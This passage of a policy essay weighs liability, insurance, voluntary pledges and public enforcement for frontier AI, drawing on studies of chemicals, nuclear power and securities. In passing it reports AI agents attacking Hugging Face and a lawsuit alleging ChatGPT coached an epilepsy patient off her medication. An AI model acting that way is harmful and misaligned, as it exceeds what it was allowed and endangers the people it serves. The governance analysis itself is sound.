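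Weil would also require developers to carry insurance coverage that increases with the dangers of their models. An insurer covering the full $100 billion would have to charge at least $100 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it, so the developer would pay for the precaution to get the lower premium. If no insurer would cover a model at an affordable price, the developer could not use it, which would make insurers a kind of private licensing body.

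### Objections to Weil's plan

The punitive damages work only if near misses are fairly common. In the example, the company can pay at most $20 billion for each near miss, so near misses must be at least four times as likely as the disaster. Weil's approach fits dangers that grow gradually much better than sudden ones, because a model that behaved well until it was capable of something catastrophic would give courts no smaller case in which to award punitive damages.

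A lawsuit over a near miss also needs a plaintiff with an injury and a reason to sue. The attack on Hugging Face is probably the clearest near miss so far, but Hugging Face has not sued. It worked with OpenAI to deal with the breach, and its investigators found little effect on customers. The Medicare portal belonged to a government agency in another country. LASST was willing to sue, but its injury is too slight for a jury to sensibly base billions in damages on it.

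American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If a near miss did $100 million of damage, an $8 billion award would be 80 times as much. Judges may also consider the harm that an act could have caused, which gives Weil an argument, but they have not accepted anything on this scale. The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, with experts on each side disagreeing by factors of a thousand. Such an award would be even harder to win in Japan, where the Supreme Court refused in 1997 to enforce the punitive part of a Californian judgment because punishing wrongdoers through private damages was contrary to Japanese public order.

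Compulsory insurance has a practical limit because nobody sells cover for unlimited harm. Nuclear power is the usual comparison. A 1957 American law caps that industry's liability at the insurance available to it, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability*. The cap has recently been around $16 billion, less than a sixth of the harm in the example. It helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the size of an accident. Insurers would also need to measure how much a given safeguard reduces a very rare risk, and they have no record of AI disasters to work from. Many states, including California, do not allow insurance to cover punitive damages, so Weil's two proposals would not work well together there without new legislation.

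For voluntary oversight, the most serious objection is that his plan would punish companies for admitting near misses. OpenAI told Australia by email about a breach that the victim had not noticed. If that email might have led to an $8 billion award, OpenAI's lawyers would have had a strong reason to stop it. A legislature could respond by making disclosure compulsory and penalising concealment more heavily than the near miss itself. Officials would then need powers to find out what companies had hidden, so the plan would depend on the public enforcement it was supposed to supplement.

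These objections do not defeat the plan entirely. Even uncertain punitive damages would add something to the $10 million that the developer in the example expects to save, and a company that thinks only about money would respond to a dollar of expected liability as it would to a dollar of certain fines. But nobody should rely on punitive damages alone to prevent a disaster, and Weil himself doesn't treat tort law as a complete answer.

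### Pledges as evidence of reasonable care

Lawsuits could also make soft law more effective without a new statute. A negligence claim depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a court needs some standard for judging that. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have legal force for this reason. A jury could consult the American government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk or the 2023 White House commitments, and ask why a developer had not done what they recommended.

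A 1932 case supports them. Two tugboats lost barges of coal in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. The court held the owners liable even though most tugs at the time carried no radio, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could save. An AI company therefore cannot defend a missing safeguard merely by showing that its competitors also lack it. By the same reasoning, the developer in the earlier example was negligent because it would not spend $20 million to prevent $50 million in expected harm. But that finding would come after the disaster, and the company would still lack the other $80 billion.

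The government's guidance on generative AI suggests that developers should have a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues conclude that many companies seemed to have no such plan and so were already breaching a duty of care. This overstates the law, because a voluntary framework is only evidence of what reasonable care requires, and a court may reject it as too strict, too vague or irrelevant to the accident. A claimant must also prove that the missing plan caused the injury. American courts are also wary of treating a company's internal rules as the legal standard, particularly when those rules demand more than the law does.

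Plaintiffs are nevertheless using companies' published promises. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had planned her withdrawal from her medication over about 25 days. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that their lawyers rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models behave. The Spec treats refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a fixed rule but gives less weight to its guidance on medical advice. The parents argue that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and chose not to build one where it could have saved their daughter. OpenAI called her death heartbreaking and said it had since withdrawn the model. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states that sued in October make a more direct claim,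 that OpenAI broke its pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research.

A company lawyer who read these complaints would want future pledges to be shorter and, ideally, to commit the company to nothing that a plaintiff could measure. The detail in a document such as the Model Spec makes it useful both to outside researchers and in court. Stephenson's nursing homes faced the same problem when plaintiffs sued over rules that the industry had helped to write. The effect on AI developers would be hard to measure, because lawyers' advice is confidential and a company that weakens a pledge can usually give another reason, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

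How much a company protects itself by saying less depends on the kind of claim. In a deception case like those the eight states brought, the company is accused of not doing what it promised, so making fewer promises does protect it. Silence helps much less in a negligence case, because jurors can compare a silent developer with a competitor that published a better safeguard, and the tugboat ruling allows them to find the whole industry careless. Honest records of its precautions may also help a company defend itself. Kierans and colleagues cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good safety records could reduce a nuclear operator's liability.

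Legislators can reduce companies' temptation to stay silent. SB 53 already does so by making large developers publish a safety framework, though they can keep it vague. A state could go further and exclude a company's promises as evidence in court when they exceed what the law requires, much as courts often exclude evidence of repairs made after an injury. That would encourage more candid pledges than a general safe harbour would, and injured people could still sue over the company's conduct. But they would lose some of their best evidence, including the kind that the Raines and Wan's parents found without a court order.

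## What studies of other industries found

AI companies' pledges and the lawsuits over chatbots are too recent to show whether either prevents accidents. Researchers have much more evidence from chemicals, nuclear power and securities, where they could follow companies for a decade or compare dozens of countries. But each industry differs from frontier AI in ways that affect how far the findings apply to AI.

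### What a threat of regulation is worth

Industries tend to adopt voluntary codes when the public and the government think badly of them. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them in industries considered untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control. Companies in that position may act voluntarily to prevent legislation.

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled when it makes sense for companies to regulate themselves to prevent a law. People who want a law have to spend time and money organising and lobbying for it. Companies can discourage them by cleaning up just enough that a campaign no longer seems worth the effort. The companies will usually do less than the law would have required, but everyone avoids a political fight. The economists also found that toxic releases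 fell more in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups. This fits the model, but members of such groups also complain to newspapers and plant managers, so companies may have been responding to more than the prospect of a law.

The legal scholar Guy Halfteck argued in *Legislative Threats* (2008) that legislators can change an industry's behaviour by credibly threatening to pass a statute, even if they never pass it.

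A simple calculation captures much of both accounts. A company that cares only about money complies with a request if complying costs less than the expected saving, which is the law's cost to the company multiplied by the reduction in the law's probability. Suppose compliance costs $5 million and the law would cost $40 million. If compliance reduces the probability of the law from 30 to 10 per cent, the expected saving is $8 million (20 per cent of $40 million), so the company complies. If its own choice reduces the probability by only 2 percentage points, the expected saving is $0.8 million, so it refuses. The company breaks even at a reduction of 12.5 percentage points.

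In a large industry, one company's choice rarely makes much difference. Suppose ten similar companies could together reduce the probability of a law from 30 to 10 per cent, with each contributing 2 percentage points. The table shows each company's expected cost in millions of dollars, including compliance and the possible law.

| | It complies | It refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The nine others comply | 9.0 | 4.8 |
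| None of the others complies | 16.2 | 12.0 |

It costs each of the ten companies $9 million if they all comply and $12 million if they all refuse. But whatever the others do, each company saves $4.2 million by refusing, which economists call free riding.

Even with only two equal leading developers, each would account for 10 points, worth $4 million, which is less than the $5 million cost. But a small group can more easily agree that each will comply if the others do, and notice when one does not. Joint signings may help in this way because they make a company's absence obvious, though that was not enough to make Microsoft sign the White House accord.

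A company also has less reason to comply when a law is unlikely in the first place. If a law has only a 10 per cent chance of passing, removing that chance saves the company an expected $4 million, so it still refuses a $5 million request. President Trump therefore weakened his own accord when he ruled out federal regulation. The calculation also does not apply to companies that want a law. Anthropic's chief executive has asked for rules that would bind every American frontier developer, and a company that expects to gain from such rules has no reason to make concessions to avoid them.

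A voluntary promise can also affect whether a law passes by changing what voters want. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers asked people whether they supported strict environmental laws, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food, then described a voluntary alternative and asked again. The alternative varied between 30 and 70 per cent recycled content, and between half the companies and all of them taking part. The number of companies affected support more than how much they promised. If legislators follow public opinion, an industry's easiest defence against a law may be a modest promise that everyone signs. The experiment measured opinions rather than votes in a legislature, but the incentive it suggests would apply equally to AI pledges.

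### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is one of the best-studied promises of this kind. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and people who did not live near a plant hardly distinguished one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association created the programme and required every member to adopt it.

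Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The code on pollution, for example, required companies to keep reducing waste without specifying by how much. Each company assessed its own progress, its chief executive signed the assessment, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it expelled none in the first decade.

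The best-known test of Responsible Care is King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency to follow 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount they predicted from its size and line of business.

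Firms with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to be members, and members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the difference in the rate of reduction was no longer statistically significant, but that estimate relied only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The safest reading is that membership did not speed up improvement; the evidence that it slowed improvement is weaker.

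King and Lenox suggest that membership helped hide poor standards, because a company with poor standards could point to the same programme as a company with good ones, and outsiders could not easily tell them apart. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three related problems: poor performers join to hide their performance, some members sign the code without following it, and others leave the effort to their competitors.

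The study measured only emissions, which are one of several subjects the codes cover. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, possibly because Responsible Care had directed public attention towards them, in which case the programme did some good, though mainly among companies that had not joined.

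Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger re-examined the programme in 2013 using data from a longer period. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* they estimated that members' plants emitted about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants, a worse result for the programme than King and Lenox's. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* they estimated that membership cut accidents by more than two-thirds.

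A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Companies may therefore work hard on the parts of a voluntary code that also protect them. AI developers have a similar interest in stopping agents that might damage the developers' own systems. They have less to lose when a criminal uses their model against a hospital, unless the hospital can sue or their customers hear about it.

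The trade association later made the programme stricter. In 2002 an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to join a security programme with third-party verification. Basta, writing in the trade press, thought it remarkable that a programme that may have started as a defence against regulation came to require audits. According to a government report that King cites in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his and Lenox's research played a direct role in improving the programme.

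That research was possible only because federal law had for years required factories to report their emissions, whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care. Nobody has comparable figures for AI developers, so Wang and colleagues had to score those companies on what the companies chose to publish.

### Why some companies keep their promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel followed American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had joined a federal programme that reduced penalties for companies that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations. Short and Toffel treated joining as a promise to self-police, and looked at whether compliance improved afterwards.

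Facilities were more likely to keep their promise when inspectors closely watched both them and their competitors, and less likely if they had joined the programme under an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a history of poor compliance were also significantly less likely to keep it, so the programme worked worst for the companies that most needed to improve. Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* attributes the main result to regulators' "watchful eyes more than their shaking fists". Short told Ruvinsky that activists could do some of the watching.

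These findings seem to conflict with the idea that companies comply because they fear a law. Both could be true if a threat explains why a company signs a promise but not whether it carries it out. A company that signs to remove a threat has what it wanted once it signs, so only someone who keeps checking can tell whether it follows through. Anthropic, for example, promised the US government closer cooperation in June 2026 while officials were blocking two of its models. The study gives officials a reason to check on those promises long after they lifted the controls.

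Inspectors do not choose facilities at random, and companies that report their own violations may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. The facilities had also promised to obey a law that already carried penalties. Most AI pledges cover conduct that no law required when the pledges were made, so a developer that breaks one has less to fear than a factory that breaks the Clean Air Act. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

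### Nuclear operators as hostages

Supporters of self-regulation usually point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, which American electricity companies founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees described INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could lead the public to close all of them.

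INPO sends teams of engineers, some from other companies, to inspect each plant and grade it. At private meetings, chief executives learn how their plants compare, and a poor grade is embarrassing. Rees judged INPO highly successful in making plants safer, and unplanned emergency shutdowns fell sharply in the decade or so after it opened.

INPO also had a powerful regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice showed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which could then inspect the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. Peer pressure is much easier to apply when a company knows that its peers can call in a regulator with that power.

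Rees's book is a detailed case study without a comparison group. The commission tightened its own requirements after Three Mile Island, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to INPO. Utilities also faced little competition and could often recover the cost of repairs from their customers.

| | Chemicals, 1990s | Nuclear power under INPO | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | About 1,500, roughly a tenth of them members | A few dozen operators | About 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments |
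| Competition | Strong | Weak | Very strong |
| Outside checks | Public emissions data | Regular inspections by peers and the regulator | Some government tests, by permission in Britain and the United States |
| Power to stop operations | Public authorities, for breaches of environmental law | The regulator can close a plant | Strong in China and on paper in the EU; uncertain elsewhere |

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and they share a reputation. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, officials began asking its competitors questions too. But the developers' association, the Frontier Model Forum, does not grade its members.

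Competition is probably the most important difference. A nuclear operator that closed a reactor for repairs did not expect a rival to take its customers, whereas Anthropic cited that kind of concern about rivals as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. Nuclear engineers also had decades of experience with broadly similar machines, which made it easier to agree on good practice. AI models change much faster, and developers still disagree about how to tell whether one is dangerous.

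The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) depends on secrecy for its inspections. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to withhold INPO reports that it had received voluntarily and in confidence. Plant staff can speak more freely to inspectors when reports are confidential, but people who live near a reactor cannot read what the inspectors found. An AI version of INPO would also have to choose between candor and public access. If its reports were secret, the public would have to trust the regulator to act on a bad one.

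### Soft law in AI without enforcement

Few AI programmes have enforcement comparable to INPO's. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant collected 634 guidelines, codes, principles and similar programmes from 2001 to 2019 for *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Only about 31 per cent publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcing or implementing them. That figure includes mild internal measures as well as outside checks, so the share with strong enforcement is smaller.

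Gutierrez and Marchant studied what the documents contained rather than how companies behaved. A programme with no stated mechanism might still influence a company through its customers or engineers, while some stated mechanisms might never be used. Their collection ends before governments obtained the main pledges from frontier developers, and it includes many programmes on other uses of AI. It does show that organisations commonly publish AI principles without deciding who will check compliance.

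King's later essay is more useful for judging an individual programme. He writes that effective programmes usually discipline their members through outside organisations or the threat of government regulation. They also have impartial checks on compliance, often by third parties, and a forum for revising the rules. The White House accord has such a forum and a form of outside checking, but it has no penalties, and the companies choose any auditors themselves. On this evidence, it is closer to early Responsible Care than to INPO.

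### Regulators and lawsuits in the stock market

Research on voluntary programmes suggests that someone outside the industry must be able to act, but it does not show whether that should be an official or a private plaintiff. The largest body of evidence on this question concerns securities law. Sellers of new shares know more about the company than buyers do, much as an AI developer knows more about its model than its customers do.

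La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2006), in *What Works in Securities Laws?*, compared the laws on new share issues in 49 countries. They scored how much companies had to disclose, how easily investors could recover losses in court, and what formal powers the regulator had. Countries with stronger disclosure and liability rules tended to have larger and more active stock markets, but they found little evidence that public enforcement helped. The World Bank accordingly advised governments that private monitoring and enforcement did more for financial markets than public measures.

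In an earlier draft from October 2002, *What Works in Securities Laws?*, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2002) had concluded that public enforcement did benefit securities markets, especially in countries with efficient bureaucracies. Researchers often revise their results as their data improve, but this reversal on a central question suggests that the answer depended heavily on how La Porta and his colleagues measured enforcement.

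Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, objected that regulators often have powers they never use. France's securities regulator scored highly for formal powers, but its budget, relative to the size of the economy, was about a third of the average. Two leading indices of formal powers also disagreed about which countries had strong regulators. Jackson and Roe therefore measured regulators' staff and budgets instead. Canada had nearly 39 securities regulators per million people, while Spain had slightly more than eight.

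Their main sample covered staffing in 38 countries and budgets in 34. They compared these figures with stock market value, trading volume, the number of domestic companies listed and the number of new listings. When they also accounted for disclosure and liability rules, staffing still had a statistically significant link with stronger markets in 19 of 20 tests. Disclosure was also linked with stronger markets in many tests. The index of investors' ability to sue was rarely significant and was sometimes linked with weaker markets. The results for public enforcement, however, weakened when the researchers limited the influence of unusual countries.

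This is weak evidence that lawsuits over AI would fail. Jackson and Roe explain that American shareholder suits often move money from one group of innocent shareholders to another, while the executives responsible pay little and the lawyers collect large fees. A patient who sues an AI developer is not one of its owners, so the payment moves the cost of the injury from the victim to the company that may have caused it, which gives the company a clearer reason to take care.

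The findings on disclosure are more relevant to frontier AI. La Porta and his colleagues counted disclosure as part of private enforcement because investors use the information. But as Jackson and Roe point out, regulators set the disclosure rules and punish companies that break them, so the success of disclosure is also evidence for public enforcement. The state laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois also combine disclosure with public enforcement.

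Neither study could establish cause and effect by comparing countries. A country with a large stock market has more investors demanding protection and more money to pay regulators, so a large market may lead to more regulatory staff, rather than more staff helping the market grow. Jackson and Roe thought causation probably ran in both directions.

Later research has strengthened the case for public enforcement. In *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Jackson and Jeffery Zhang write that studies with better data have established that enforcement affects markets. Jackson is defending his own earlier result, but other researchers have found similar effects. *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation* (2016), by Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz, used the different dates on which EU countries put two securities directives into force.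 Shares became easier to trade after the rules took effect, particularly in countries that implemented them more strictly. The staggered dates make reverse causation much less likely, but the study tested rules and supervision together and did not compare them with lawsuits.

The securities research also gives some support to informal oversight. Jackson and Roe measured regulators by their staff and budgets partly because British and Japanese regulators relied on discussion and administrative guidance, and counting fines would have made them look weaker than they were. An agency with enough experts may notice problems early and persuade companies to correct them. Measured by staff and budget, Britain's AI institute looks stronger than its American counterpart, which has much less money. But the securities regulators in the study generally had some legal authority to fall back on, which the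 British institute lacks. The EU's AI Office has strong powers but few safety staff.

The size of a stock market is also a poor guide to safety, because it measures whether investors trust the rules enough to buy shares. Regulators of frontier AI have to prevent events that may never have happened before, so years without a disaster could mean that they did their job well or that they were lucky.

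### American lawsuits and Japanese guidance

In *Adversarial Legalism* (2001), the political scientist Robert Kagan argued that Americans rely unusually heavily on lawyers and courts to make policy, carry it out and settle disputes. In his account, Americans wanted the state to protect them from more dangers but distrusted powerful officials, so they gave citizens and companies many chances to go to court. Other rich democracies left more of these decisions to civil servants and experts.

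Kagan thought the American approach was slow, costly and unpredictable, and that it made companies defensive. He also credited it with letting outsiders challenge officials who had become too close to an industry. In Japan, the pollution victims of the 1960s gained a similar way to challenge officials when they took their claims from government mediators to court.

He and Lee Axelrad tested part of this argument in *Regulatory Encounters* (2000), a collection of case studies of multinational companies that ran similar operations in the United States and another country. American regulation usually involved more detailed rules, more legal conflict and higher costs, but the companies' environmental and safety practices usually differed much less. In the case closest to this subject, Kazumasu Aoki and John Cioffi compared how one manufacturer handled industrial waste in the United States and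 Japan. American officials relied on detailed rules and penalties, whereas Japanese officials made more use of informal guidance. The company's Japanese operations performed at least as well, with less legal expense and less hostility towards the regulator.

That is some of the best evidence for guidance, but it comes from a few large companies that agreed to let researchers in. Such companies often apply the same internal standards in every country, which would make national differences look smaller. Japan also had binding waste laws, and its officials could visit the factories, whereas a foreign AI developer may do all its testing abroad.

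European regulation may be becoming more like American regulation. In *Eurolegalism* (2011), the political scientist Daniel Kelemen argued that the EU increasingly relied on strict legal rules and rights that people could enforce in court, partly because it had too few officials to supervise everything. The EU's new product liability rules fit his account much better than its rules on frontier models, which rely on enforcement by the Commission rather than on private claims.
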